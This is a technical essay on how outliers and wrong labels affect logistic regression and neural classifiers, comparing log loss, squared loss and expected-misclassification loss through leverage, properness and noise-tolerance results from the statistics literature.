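The multiplying power of an extreme input is called leverage, and one common measure of it comes from ordinary linear regression. In a model with one weight and no intercept, a point's leverage is its squared input divided by the sum of all the squared inputs. Victoria-Feser (2000), in *Robust Logistic Regression for Binomial Responses*, cites a rule of thumb that twice the average leverage is high. In the example with 101 points, the average is about 0.01. The outlier's leverage equals the average at c = 1 and rises to 0.80 at c = 20.

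Leverage depends only on the inputs. To see what a point does to the fitted weights, one also needs its label, and the influence function combines the two. It measures how fast the fitted weights change as one adds a very small share of data at a given input with a given label. For logistic regression, Victoria-Feser gives

influence = J⁻¹ × (y − μ) × x

Here y is the recorded label (0 or 1), μ is the predicted probability of class 1, and x is the input. J is the curvature of the average loss, which for a single weight is the average of μ(1 − μ)x² over the data. The size of y − μ is 1 − p, so the formula is the point's pull on the weight divided by the curvature. Switching a label therefore has a bounded influence, while moving an input can have an unbounded one.

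Even a bounded influence can be large, because J is small when the model is confident about nearly every point. At margins of 5 and inputs of size 1, J is about 0.0066, so dividing by it multiplies a point's pull by 150. At margins of 10, it multiplies the pull by about 22,000. This is the same late-training effect, measured in the fitted weights instead of the slope.

In *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, Victoria-Feser (2002) warns against concluding that wrong labels are harmless because influence is bounded in y. Victoria-Feser tested wrong labels and extreme inputs separately, using simulated datasets of 50 or 100 points with two inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. One experiment involved switching the labels of a randomly chosen share of the points. In another, Victoria-Feser kept the labels but changed one of the two inputs to 10, far outside the usual range, for some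 of the points.

The effect of wrong labels depended on the true weights. With one set of weights and 100 points, the log-loss estimates of some weights stayed almost unbiased with up to 5% of the labels wrong, but with another set, 1% was enough to bias the estimates. A single extreme input could bias the estimates of all the weights. The most robust method overall reduced the influence of points with surprising labels and points with extreme inputs, and could withstand at least 3% of either kind of contamination.

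These results concern the size of the weights, which statisticians often want to interpret. A classifier's accuracy can be much less sensitive to a wrong label. If the label shrinks all the weights and the intercept by the same factor, the predicted probabilities move towards 0.5, but no prediction changes class.

### How outliers shrink the weights

Before these experiments, Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, described fits that minimise log loss as extremely sensitive to both outlying labels and extreme inputs, and developed measures for finding such points. These measures need little extra computation because they reuse numbers from the fitting procedure.

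*Binary Regression Models for Contaminated Data* (Copas, 1988) proposed a model in which a few labels are misrecorded. If each label has a 1% chance of being switched, no recorded label can have a probability below 0.01, however confident the classifier is about the true class, so the log loss for any one point cannot exceed 4.6. Copas also found that outlier-resistant fitting methods produce larger weights than ordinary log loss, and concluded that these weights need shrinking.

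The gap in size could equally mean that outliers had shrunk the ordinary weights. In *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) studied the breakdown point of logistic regression trained with log loss, which is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate useless. They proved that adding outliers to a dataset whose two classes overlap can drive all the weights except the intercept to zero, and that two added points per input variable are always enough. The added outliers cannot make the weights arbitrarily large, as a single one can in ordinary linear regression.

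The proof depends on log loss being unbounded. With all weights at zero, every point has a label probability of 0.5, so the total loss is ln 2 times the number of points. For each input variable, the proof adds two points at the same very distant location, one with each label. Suppose the weights are not close to zero. If the model is confident about any of these locations, it confidently misclassifies one of the two points there, and the loss on that point alone exceeds the zero model's total. The model can avoid this only if its boundary passes close to all the distant locations. But then the boundary lies so far from the original data that the model confidently puts all of it in one class, and the loss on some original point exceeds the zero model's total. The best weights must therefore be close to zero.

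This construction fails completely under expected-misclassification loss. The two added points have the same input and opposite labels, so if the model assigns probability p to one point's label, it assigns 1 − p to the other's. Their losses, 1 − p and p, always add up to 1, so their gradients cancel exactly. Other arrangements can still do harm, as the example with c = 120 shows.

Croux and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a classic dataset of 39 observations that record whether blood vessels in the fingers constricted after a breath. The two inputs are the logarithms of the volume of air and the rate of breathing in, and the fitted weights are 5.22 and 4.63. They added one point labelled "constricted" and moved it along a diagonal line. The point had no visible effect when it was far out on the side where the model predicts constriction, but far out on the other side it drove both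 weights towards zero and brought accuracy close to 50%, no better than guessing. They call misclassified points with extreme inputs "bad leverage points".

In a simulation with 100 ordinary points and 11 bad leverage points, whose inputs were about three times as spread out, the average weights fell from about 0.15 to 0.02. The model's accuracy on the ordinary points fell less, from 63.8% to 59.4%, because the task was already hard and accuracy had little room to fall.

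A failure that shrinks weights to zero is difficult to notice. According to Croux and colleagues, standard errors, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, grow when weights go to infinity but not when they shrink to zero. An analyst who sees a weight near zero may conclude that the input doesn't matter.

Chi and Scott (2011), in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, show that outliers can disrupt automatic variable selection. They used the lasso, a penalty that sets weak weights to exactly zero, on data with one relevant input and 999 irrelevant ones. After they added five or ten outliers, the weight on the relevant input became hard to tell from the noise. When they replaced log loss with squared loss on probabilities, the outliers had almost no effect.

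The breakdown point also has problems as a measure. *Breakdown and groups* (2005) notes that in logistic regression, an estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero has a perfect breakdown point. Croux and colleagues avoid this result by counting weights of zero as a failure.

### Limiting the pull of the label and of the input

Most remedies reduce the first factor in the pull on a weight, the logit weight. The family of losses in *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* has a setting λ that runs from log loss at 0 to squared loss on probabilities at 1. With μ again the predicted probability of class 1, each point's pull under log loss is multiplied by

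μ^λ × (1 − μ) + μ × (1 − μ)^λ

At λ = 0 this equals 1 for every point. For any λ above 0, it approaches 0 as the prediction becomes extreme. According to Chi and Scott, log loss uses clean data most efficiently, and moving away from it sacrifices some of that efficiency for robustness.

*Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* (2014) applies the same family to the records of 33 leukaemia patients, predicting long survival from white-cell count and one other blood feature. One patient survived for a long time despite a count of 100,000. The paper reports that this patient noticeably affects the log-loss fit, while fits with a setting of 0.3 or more nearly match the log-loss fit without the patient. A robust method here describes the majority better by discounting a true observation, and whether that is desirable depends on what the model is for.

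One can also keep log loss and change the function that turns scores into probabilities. The robit model, which *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) recommends for data with switched labels, replaces the sigmoid with a curve based on the Student-t distribution. This curve approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly, so the label of a badly misclassified point gets a higher probability than it would under the sigmoid. Far out on the wrong side, a point's pull on the score shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 / |m|. When the margin is this bad because the input is extreme, the pull on the weight levels off, since the growing input offsets the shrinking pull on the score.

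All these methods reduce the pull of points with extreme predictions, but an extreme input does not always produce an extreme prediction. Its logit may be close to zero because the weights are still small, as at the start of training in the example with c = 120, or because the input is extreme only in a direction that does not affect the logit. The logit weight is then near its maximum and is multiplied by the full input.

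Reducing the weight of extreme inputs, whatever their labels, can close the gap. Croux and colleagues gave such points a weight of zero and minimised log loss on the rest. In their simulation, this kept accuracy at 63.5% despite the bad leverage points. On clean data, however, it nearly doubled the mean squared error of the model's estimated weights, because it also discarded extreme inputs with correct labels. *Implementing the Bianco and Yohai estimator for logistic regression* (Croux and Haesbroeck, 2003) gives a fast algorithm for a bounded loss and considers a version that also weights the inputs.

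Statisticians still disagree about how widely to use such weighting. In *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles*, Valdora and Yohai (2026) find that a bounded loss is often enough without weighting in related models, such as those for counts. They warn that weighting can remove extreme but correct points, which gives the remaining outliers more influence. For logistic regression, however, they regard the need for weighting as established.

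None of this is certain to work when there are many inputs. *Robust and Sparse Generalized Linear Models for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) tested classifiers with 100 training points and 100 or 200 inputs, of which only ten mattered. Two versions of an established robust method, which fits the model to the least outlying part of the data, often had larger errors than the ordinary lasso with log loss.

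### What takes the place of the input in a network

The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier. Its inputs are the features that the earlier layers compute, so a point's pull on a last-layer weight is its logit weight times a feature value. An image can have high leverage there only if its features are extreme. Many networks, including the one that Janocha and Czarnecki trained on CIFAR-10, rescale their features during training, which probably makes very large values less common. The ImageNet photograph of a suspension bridge labelled as a pier is ordinary, and there is no obvious reason for its features to be much larger than those of other bridge photographs. It is therefore more like the outlier at c = 1 than the one at c = 120.

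The comparison has limits because, as Janocha and Czarnecki conclude, intuitions from linear models rarely transfer to deep networks. In particular, a deep network can often fit an outlier without fitting the other points worse, by changing its predictions only for very similar inputs. They tested this on 800 random points in a square, each with one of four labels chosen at random, so that a network could lower its training error only by memorising. Networks trained with log loss could fit such data, but those trained with expected-misclassification loss struggled.

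The logit weights may explain this. Under log loss, a misclassified point keeps nearly its full weight until the network fits it, while the weights of the other points shrink as the network learns them. A wrong label may therefore harm a deep network by being memorised, but have little effect on the rest of the error surface once the network has fitted it.

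## Honest probabilities: what log loss secures and expected misclassification gives up

Limiting the influence of badly misclassified points has a drawback even when every label is right, because an input does not always determine its class. Suppose a classifier cannot distinguish between a hundred blurred photographs, of which 70 show dogs and 30 show cats. It has to make the same prediction for all of them, and the honest prediction is a probability of 0.7 for "dog". Training with log loss leads to this prediction, while training with expected-misclassification loss pushes the probability towards 1.

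### Proper losses

Let q_j be the true probability of class j and r_j the probability that the model reports for it. The expected loss of a report is its average loss over the classes, weighted by q_j. A loss is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the example of a human forecaster, who minimizes the strictly proper loss they expect by reporting exactly what they believe.

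The proof that log loss is strictly proper needs only one fact about logarithms: ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Take the expected log loss of the honest report and subtract that of any other report r:

sum of q_j × ln(r_j / q_j) ≤ sum of q_j × (r_j / q_j − 1)

= (sum of r_j) − (sum of q_j)

= 0

The honest report therefore never has the higher expected loss, and the two are equal only if r_j = q_j for every class. (If some class has a true probability of zero, it drops out of the sums, and the last line becomes "at most 0".)

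For expected-misclassification loss, the expected value is

sum of q_j × (1 − r_j) = 1 − (sum of q_j × r_j)

The expected misclassification loss is linear in the predicted probabilities. If the true probabilities are 0.7 for dogs and 0.3 for cats, moving 0.01 of predicted probability from cats to dogs lowers the loss by 0.01 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.004, whatever the starting prediction. The loss keeps falling as more probability moves to dogs, so it is lowest when the model puts all the probability on dogs, the most likely class.

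The table gives the expected losses for the blurred photographs.

| Reported probability of "dog" | Log loss | Expected-misclassification loss | Squared loss on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.304 | 0.59 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The slopes lead to the same result. Let r be the reported probability of "dog". Under log loss, each dog pulls the margin up with a weight of 1 − r and each cat pulls it down with a weight of r, so the average pull is 0.7(1 − r) − 0.3r = 0.7 − r, which is zero at r = 0.7. Under expected-misclassification loss, dogs and cats have the same weight, r(1 − r), so the average pull is 0.4r(1 − r). This is positive for every r between 0 and 1, so the margin keeps growing, though more and more slowly as r approaches 1. If training stops early, r may therefore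 end up between 0.7 and 1.

Someone who only wants the most likely class can ignore this difference, because the answer is "dog" in either case. The difference matters a great deal when some mistakes are worse than others. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act on any probability above 1/11. A model that minimises expected misclassification outputs 0 both for a patient whose true probability is 0.3 and for one whose true probability is 0.001.

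### Squared loss is bounded and proper

It would be easy to blame the bound for this, but squared loss on probabilities never exceeds 2 and is strictly proper. Its expected value is

1 − 2 × (sum of q_j × r_j) + (sum of r_j²) = (sum of (r_j − q_j)²) + 1 − (sum of q_j²)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when the report is honest. Squared loss penalizes concentrated predictions, which keeps the report from going past 0.7.

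For two-class problems, Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, give a quick test of properness, which they trace to work from the 1960s. If r is the reported probability of class 1, the test divides the size of the loss's slope in r by 1 − r for label 1 and by r for the other label. A differentiable loss is proper if and only if the two results agree for every r. Log loss passes because both results are 1 / (r(1 − r)), and squared loss passes because both are 4. Expected-misclassification loss fails because its results, 1 / (1 − r) and 1 / r, agree only at r = 0.5.

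For a proper loss, the shared value is a weight that sets how strongly the expected loss responds to a dishonest report. The slope of the expected loss in r is this weight times r − q, where q is the true probability of class 1. Log loss and squared loss have the same weight at r = 0.5, but at r = 0.001 the weight of log loss is 250 times as large. Both losses therefore have the same best report, but log loss penalizes mistakes about rare events much more heavily.

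### The case for severity

Statisticians and philosophers have argued about this difference for decades. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, which was published the next year and later reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (1992). He wanted to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately, and he noted a connection with information theory.

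McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* explains log loss in terms of information. With logarithms to base 2, log loss is the number of bits of information a forecaster gains on learning what happened, so a lower loss means the forecaster knew more beforehand. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of 1/4 gains 2 bits if it rains and about 0.4 if it stays dry.

A stronger argument for log loss is that, with three or more possible outcomes, it is the only proper score, up to a constant multiple, that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966, assuming that the score is differentiable. McCutcheon shows that differentiability follows from the other conditions if the score always improves as that probability rises.

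The proof is short. Write the loss as f(x), where x is the reported probability of the actual outcome, and start from an honest report. Moving a tiny amount of probability from the second class to the first changes the expected loss in proportion to q₁f′(q₁) − q₂f′(q₂). At a minimum this must be zero, so

q₁ × f′(q₁) = q₂ × f′(q₂)

With three or more classes, q₁ and q₂ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. The product x × f′(x) must therefore be the same for every x, and the only functions with this property that equal 0 at x = 1 are multiples of ln x. With two classes, q₂ is always 1 − q₁, so the condition is much weaker and squared loss meets it too.

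This result limits the design of losses for noisy labels. Log loss is unbounded, so with three or more classes, no bounded loss that depends only on the label probability p can be strictly proper. Expected-misclassification loss is bounded and depends only on p, but it does not reward honest probabilities. Squared loss is bounded and strictly proper, but it also depends on how the model spreads the rest of the probability.

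It is debatable whether squared loss should depend on how a forecaster divides probability among outcomes that didn't happen. McCutcheon imagines tossing a coin and rolling a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a 1/3 chance of showing a six and Beatrice thinks 1/2. Their probabilities for heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six are therefore (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The coin lands heads, so the die isn't rolled, but Amy's squared loss is still higher than Beatrice's (0.140 against 0.135) because they disagreed about the die.

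Squared loss can be lower for the forecaster who gave the actual outcome less probability. If the first of three outcomes occurs, a forecast of (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a squared loss of 0.50 and one of (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) has 0.41. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* examines such rankings and concludes that squared loss performs poorly relative to log loss.

The ranking can also depend on how the events are grouped. In another of McCutcheon's examples, one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, and a second gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. Adding the squared losses for each city gives 1.00 for the first forecaster and 0.97 for the second. Scoring the four combinations of weather as a single forecast reverses the order, with losses of 0.75 and 0.84. Log loss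 gives 1.39 and 1.32 either way, because the loss on a joint forecast of independent events equals the sum of the losses on the separate forecasts.

Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, argues that log loss is the most selective of the standard losses. Vovk studies algorithms that make a long series of two-class predictions, and calls an algorithm optimal for a data sequence if its total loss stays within a constant of the loss of an ideal predictor with unlimited computing time. Any algorithm that is optimal under log loss is also optimal under squared loss. But an algorithm can be optimal under squared loss while its excess log loss grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of predictions.

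This can happen with rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.001 and a model always reports 0.002. Over a million predictions, the model's expected loss exceeds that of reporting the true probability by about 307 under log loss and only 2 under squared loss. If the event is a fraudulent payment, the model predicts twice as many frauds as there are, and squared loss barely penalizes the error.

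### The case against it

The economist Reinhard Selten thought log loss was far too sensitive to such differences. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), he wanted a measure for comparing how well rival theories predict experimental results, and proved that four desirable properties single out squared loss.

According to McCutcheon, Selten objected that log loss makes it an "unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something that is merely very improbable. If it happens, the loss is infinite, and no later success can make up for it. Selten also called log loss hypersensitive, because two sets of probabilities can be arbitrarily close while their expected losses differ by an arbitrarily large amount. There is usually no good theoretical reason to set a very small probability at 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet the choice can decide which theory scores better.

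McCutcheon defends the infinite penalty. If a forecaster declares an event impossible and it happens, the forecast has been refuted, and a forecaster who believed it would have accepted bets against the event at any odds and lost them all. The penalty is finite for any probability above zero. If an outcome that the forecaster gave a one-in-a-trillion chance happens, the penalty is about 40 bits, or 27.6 in the natural logarithms used for training.

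On hypersensitivity, McCutcheon points out that very small probabilities seldom matter on average. If a coin has a 10⁻⁵ chance of landing on its edge or getting lost, reporting that chance as 10⁻¹⁰ raises the expected log loss by about 0.0001, and reporting it as 10⁻⁵⁰ raises it by about 0.001. The increase becomes large only for absurdly small reports, such as a probability with a billion zeros after the decimal point.

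Neutrality, one of Selten's four properties, requires that if one of two theories is true, the expected penalty for believing the other is the same whichever it is. Squared loss is neutral and log loss is not. The asymmetry of log loss is defensible because a theory that gives an event zero probability when the true probability is 1% will eventually be refuted when the event occurs, while no observation can decisively refute a theory that gives 1% to an impossible event.

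These replies are convincing for forecasts checked against what actually happened, but much weaker for training labels, where Selten's complaint has more force than in its original setting. An annotator clicking on the wrong class doesn't show that a model was wrong to give that class a probability of one in a billion. The average-case defence also weakens, because it relies on improbable outcomes being as rare as the model predicts. If 1% of labels are wrong, a model that assigns 10⁻¹⁰ to every wrong class has a log loss of 23 on one example in a hundred, which adds 0.23 to its average log loss.

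### A slip in a proof about MAE

Since expected-misclassification loss leads to dishonest reports, one needs a separate argument that it leads to the right class. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry offer one for MAE, which is twice this loss. They want to show that it is classification calibrated, meaning roughly that a classifier with a low enough expected loss also has a low error rate. (This is a weaker property than having honest probabilities, despite the name.)

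In their proof, Ghosh and colleagues mistakenly take the expected MAE of a report to be the sum of |q_j − r_j|, the distance between the report and the true probabilities, and so conclude that the honest report is the unique minimiser. But MAE measures the distance between the report and a recorded label, which has a single one and zeros elsewhere. Expected MAE is therefore the average distance to the possible labels, whereas their formula gives the distance to the average label. For the blurred photographs, their formula gives 0 for the honest report of 0.7 and 0.6 for a report of 1. The actual expected values are 0.84 and 0.60, so the report of 1 has the lower expected loss.

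They make the same substitution for squared loss, where it does no harm because the two quantities differ only by 1 − (sum of q_j²), which does not depend on the reported probabilities.

The conclusion about MAE still holds, but by a different proof. Suppose class a is the most likely and class b the runner-up. A report that ranks some other class at least as high as a can give a at most half of the probability. Its expected misclassification is lowest when it splits the probability equally between a and b, which gives 1 − (q_a + q_b)/2. Putting all the probability on a gives 1 − q_a, which is lower by (q_a − q_b)/2, or 0.2 in the dog example. Any report whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by less than this difference must therefore rank a first. The main theorem in the same paper, on noise tolerance, does not depend on this step.

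### What an honest model learns from wrong labels

A strictly proper loss leads the model to report honest probabilities for the labels it trains on. If some are wrong, these are the probabilities of the recorded labels and not of the true classes. For uniform noise with rate η and K classes, Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, write the relation as

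noisy probability = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × true probability + η/(K − 1)

If one in five of the dog and cat labels is wrong, a 0.7 probability of "dog" becomes a noisy probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2, or 0.62. Noise moves every probability towards 1/K but keeps their order as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. A model that learns the noisy probabilities exactly therefore still picks the right class. A less flexible model may not, and Reid and Williamson prove that convex proper losses are not robust to label noise in general.

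Olmin and Lindsten trained a small network with log loss on a simple two-class problem, with and without switching 20% of the labels, and stopped training early. On clean test data, accuracy was 98.4% with the noise and 99.2% without it, but the model trained on noisy labels gave visibly less confident predictions. They also prove that losses whose sum over all labels is constant, such as MAE, cannot guarantee reliable probabilities either. Log loss makes the probabilities too cautious about the true class, while expected-misclassification loss makes them too confident.

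If the noise rate is known, one can correct for its effect on the predicted probabilities. The simplest way is to train with log loss and then solve the formula for the true probability, which turns 0.62 back into (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.7. The more common way is forward correction, which uses the table of error rates between classes to convert the model's predictions into noisy probabilities during training, then applies log loss to those. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, note that with the right table and unlimited data, this recovers the same classifier as training on clean labels.

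Copas's model of misrecorded labels uses the same idea for two classes, so it caps the loss on any one point. The correction also reduces an outlier's influence. With two classes and a noise rate of η, the corrected loss is −ln((1 − 2η)p + η), and the logit weights follow from the earlier formula.

| Label probability p | Log loss | Corrected for 1% noise | Corrected for 20% noise | Expected-misclassification loss |
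|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |

With 1% noise, a point keeps most of its pull until its label probability falls close to 1%, where a labelling error becomes a serious alternative explanation. With 20% noise, the pull peaks at p = 1/3, as it does for squared loss. As the noise rate approaches 50%, the corrected loss approaches a constant minus a multiple of p, which is equivalent to expected-misclassification loss apart from scale. So one can think of expected-misclassification loss as log loss corrected for labels that are almost pure noise. On a dataset with a few per cent of errors, it starts to discount a label much too early as the label's probability falls.

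Correcting for the wrong noise rate makes the model's probabilities dishonest again. If the labels are all correct but the loss corrects for 20% noise, the model reports 0.83 when the true probability is 0.7, and 1 whenever the true probability is 0.8 or more. Olmin and Lindsten note that the true rates are seldom known in practice.

Forward correction does not stop a flexible network from memorising noisy labels, even when it uses the correct noise rates. Toner and Storkey consider a two-class problem in which the input fully determines the true class, but 40% of the labels are switched. An ideal model, which knows every true class and the noise rate but has not seen the recorded labels, has an average log loss of 0.673 on them. A network that memorises the recorded labels can reach a loss of 0 without the correction, but only 0.511 with it, because the correction turns a prediction of 1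 into 0.6. Since 0.511 is still lower than 0.673, training continues to favour memorising the errors over predicting every true class correctly. Toner and Storkey propose setting a floor at roughly the ideal model's loss and reversing the direction of training whenever the average loss on a batch falls below it.

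## When random label errors leave the best classifier unchanged

Unlike forward correction, expected-misclassification loss does not require an estimate of the noise rate when the noise is uniform, because the classifier that minimizes it on the noisy labels also minimizes it on the clean ones. This is the main theoretical argument for using this loss on data with wrong labels. The argument concerns the average effect of many random errors, and it also holds for a loss that can grow without limit on a single outlier.

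### Symmetric losses

*Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) defines a loss as noise-tolerant if the classifier with the lowest risk on noisy labels is as accurate on clean data as the classifier with the lowest risk on clean labels. Both classifiers come from the same fixed set, such as all linear classifiers, and they may differ as long as their accuracies are equal.

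Ghosh and colleagues prove that every symmetric loss is noise-tolerant under uniform noise. A loss is symmetric if, for any prediction, its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C. Let L be the loss on an example's true label. Under uniform noise with rate η, the expected loss on the recorded label is

(1 − η) × L + η/(K − 1) × (sum of the losses on the other labels)

By symmetry, the sum in brackets is C − L, so the expected loss is

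ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × L

Averaging over all examples gives

noisy risk = ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × clean risk

The multiplier of the clean risk is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. Noise then shifts and rescales every classifier's risk in the same way, so the best classifier stays the same. With ten classes, the limit is 90%, where all ten labels are equally likely and the recorded label contains no information about the true one. The proof makes no assumptions about the data or the model, and training does not require knowing η.

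The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of 1 − p over all K labels is always K − 1, which makes expected-misclassification loss symmetric. With ten classes and 40% noise, the noisy risk is 0.4 plus 0.556 times the clean risk. A perfect classifier's risk rises from 0 to 0.4, while the risk of one that gives every class a probability of 0.1 stays at 0.9.

The table shows the sums for a two-class problem.

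| Probability of class 1 | Log loss, summed over both labels | Expected misclassification, summed | Squared loss, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.41 | 1 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 4.62 | 1 | 1.96 |
| 0.999999 | 13.82 | 1 | 2.00 |

Log loss is not symmetric. With two classes, its noisy risk is (1 − 2η) times the clean risk, plus η times the average of the sum in the second column. For confident predictions, that sum is roughly the size of the margin. Random label errors therefore add a penalty for confidence that is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

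Squared loss on probabilities is bounded but not symmetric, because its sum over the classes varies between K − 1 and 2K − 2. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this bounded sum makes it more robust than log loss, but their theorem does not cover it. A symmetric loss that is never negative must be bounded, because none of its values can exceed the constant sum C. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) makes this point for two classes. A symmetric loss that can be negative may be unbounded.

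Symmetry isn't necessary for noise tolerance either. Manwani and Sastry consider linear classifiers fitted by least squares, which applies squared loss to the raw score with labels of −1 and 1. This loss isn't symmetric, but uniform noise just multiplies the best weights and intercept by 1 − 2η. This rescales the scores without changing their signs, so the predictions stay the same.

### Three points and a threshold

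Manwani and Sastry use three points to show that log loss is not noise-tolerant. Two are negative, at x = 5 and x = 10, and one is positive, at x = 11. The model's score is x − t, and training can change only the threshold t. Any threshold between 10 and 11 classifies all three points correctly.

On clean labels, log loss is lowest at t = 10.51. If each label has a 30% chance of flipping, the expected log loss is lowest at t = 9.86, where the model misclassifies x = 10. Expected-misclassification loss is lowest at t = 10.53 with or without the flips. The table adds three variants, two of them also from Manwani and Sastry. Exponential loss is exp(−m), where m is the margin, and hinge loss is the larger of 1 − m and 0.

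| Loss | What training can change | Best threshold, clean labels | Best threshold, 30% flips | x = 10 after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected misclassification | threshold | 10.53 | 10.53 | right |
| Log loss | threshold | 10.51 | 9.86 | wrong |
| Exponential loss | threshold | 10.50 | 8.31 | wrong |
| Log loss | threshold and slope | approaches 10.5 as the slope grows | 10.17 | right |
| Hinge loss | threshold and slope | any between 10 and 11 | 8.00 | wrong |

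Under log loss, the easiest point to classify causes the mistake. Suppose the threshold is at 10.5 and the labels are noisy. The points at 10 and 11 pull on the threshold equally hard in opposite directions, so the point at 5 determines which way it moves. The model gives this point a 0.004 probability of being positive, but 30% of its recorded labels are positive. Each wrong label counts as a heavily misclassified point and has a logit weight of 0.996, while each correct label has a weight of 0.004. The net pull is about 0.3 downwards. Under expected-misclassification loss, every label at x = 5 has a weight of 0.004, right or wrong. The correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, so the net pull is slightly upwards.

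Log loss is lowest when the predicted number of positives matches the recorded number. The recorded number is 1 on clean labels, but averages 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.3 after the flips. To match this increase, the model has to raise its predictions, which it can do only by lowering the threshold.

The failure depends on the slope being fixed. With a score of x − t, the logit at x = 5 is always 5 lower than the logit at x = 10, so the model cannot become less certain about x = 5 without raising the predicted probability that x = 10 is positive. If training can also change the slope, log loss is lowest at a slope of 0.19 and a threshold of 10.17. All three points are then on the correct side of the threshold, although x = 10 only narrowly, with a predicted probability of 0.49 of being positive. Hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise, still fails when the slope can change.

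### Errors that depend on the class or the input

The theorem needs more assumptions when some errors are more likely than others. In the earlier example of a hundred indistinguishable blurred photographs, 70 show dogs and 30 show cats. If annotators label 40% of the dogs as cats but make no mistakes on cats, the recorded labels are 42 dogs and 58 cats, and "cat" becomes the best answer under both log loss and expected-misclassification loss. With uniform noise at the same 40% rate, the recorded labels would average 54 dogs and 46 cats, and the best answer would still be "dog".

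For class-dependent noise, Ghosh and colleagues prove noise tolerance under three conditions. The loss must be symmetric and never exceed C/(K − 1), which is 1 for expected-misclassification loss. For each class, the right label must be more likely than any particular wrong one. Some classifier in the set must have a clean risk of zero. Only the last condition fails for the photographs, because no classifier can be right about all of them.

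If the error rates are known, a simple reweighting removes the need for a clean risk of zero in two-class problems. Let η₁ be the share of positives that annotators mislabel and η₂ the share of negatives, with η₁ + η₂ below 1. Ghosh and colleagues, in their 2014 paper, multiply a symmetric loss on every example with a negative label by

(1 − η₁ + η₂) / (1 − η₂ + η₁)

With dogs as the positive class, this is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. The 58 "cat" labels then count as about 25, fewer than the 42 "dog" labels, so "dog" is the best answer again.

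Under input-dependent noise, the error rate is η(x) at input x. If all wrong labels remain equally likely, the noisy risk of a symmetric loss is a constant plus the average of

(1 − η(x)K/(K − 1)) × (loss on the true label)

Inputs with more label errors therefore get less weight. This does no harm if one classifier in the set has zero loss on every input, because that classifier is best under any weighting. Otherwise, every classifier in the set has some loss on some inputs, and the change in weights can change which classifier has the lowest total loss.

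Manwani and Sastry give an example with 16 points that no linear classifier can separate. The best one misclassifies two. An alternative gets one of those two right but misclassifies three points that the best one got right, so it makes four errors. Suppose the noise rate is 12.5% at the point that only the alternative gets right and 40% at each of the three that only the best one gets right. In a two-class problem the weight is 1 − 2η(x), so the first point counts for 0.75 and the other three for 0.2 each, or 0.6 together. The alternative therefore has the lower noisy risk, even under 0–1 loss.

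If the lowest clean risk is ρ, the highest noise rate at any input is η_max and there are K classes, the classifier that minimises the noisy risk has a clean risk of at most ρ / (1 − η_max × K/(K − 1)). With noise rates of up to 40%, this limit is 5ρ for two classes and 1.8ρ for ten.

Strictly, expected-misclassification loss never meets the zero-risk condition, because softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly 1. For two classes, Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry address this by multiplying the margin by a constant, which makes the loss steeper and brings it closer to 0–1 loss. If some classifier in the set gets every clean label right, and the noise rate is below 50% at every input, a large enough constant makes the loss noise-tolerant. How large it must be depends on the problem, and they suggest choosing it by testing on held-out data.

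Manwani and Sastry argue that the zero-risk condition is also less restrictive than it looks, because one can choose which labels to call clean. If the best possible answer for the blurred photographs is "dog", one can treat all hundred as dogs and count the 30 cat labels as errors, a noise rate of 30%. The best classifier then has zero clean risk under 0–1 loss by definition. But this choice raises the noise rate, which can then exceed the 50% limit. If annotators also mislabel 40% of the 70 actual dogs, 58 of the hundred labels count as errors.

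### The dispute over convex losses

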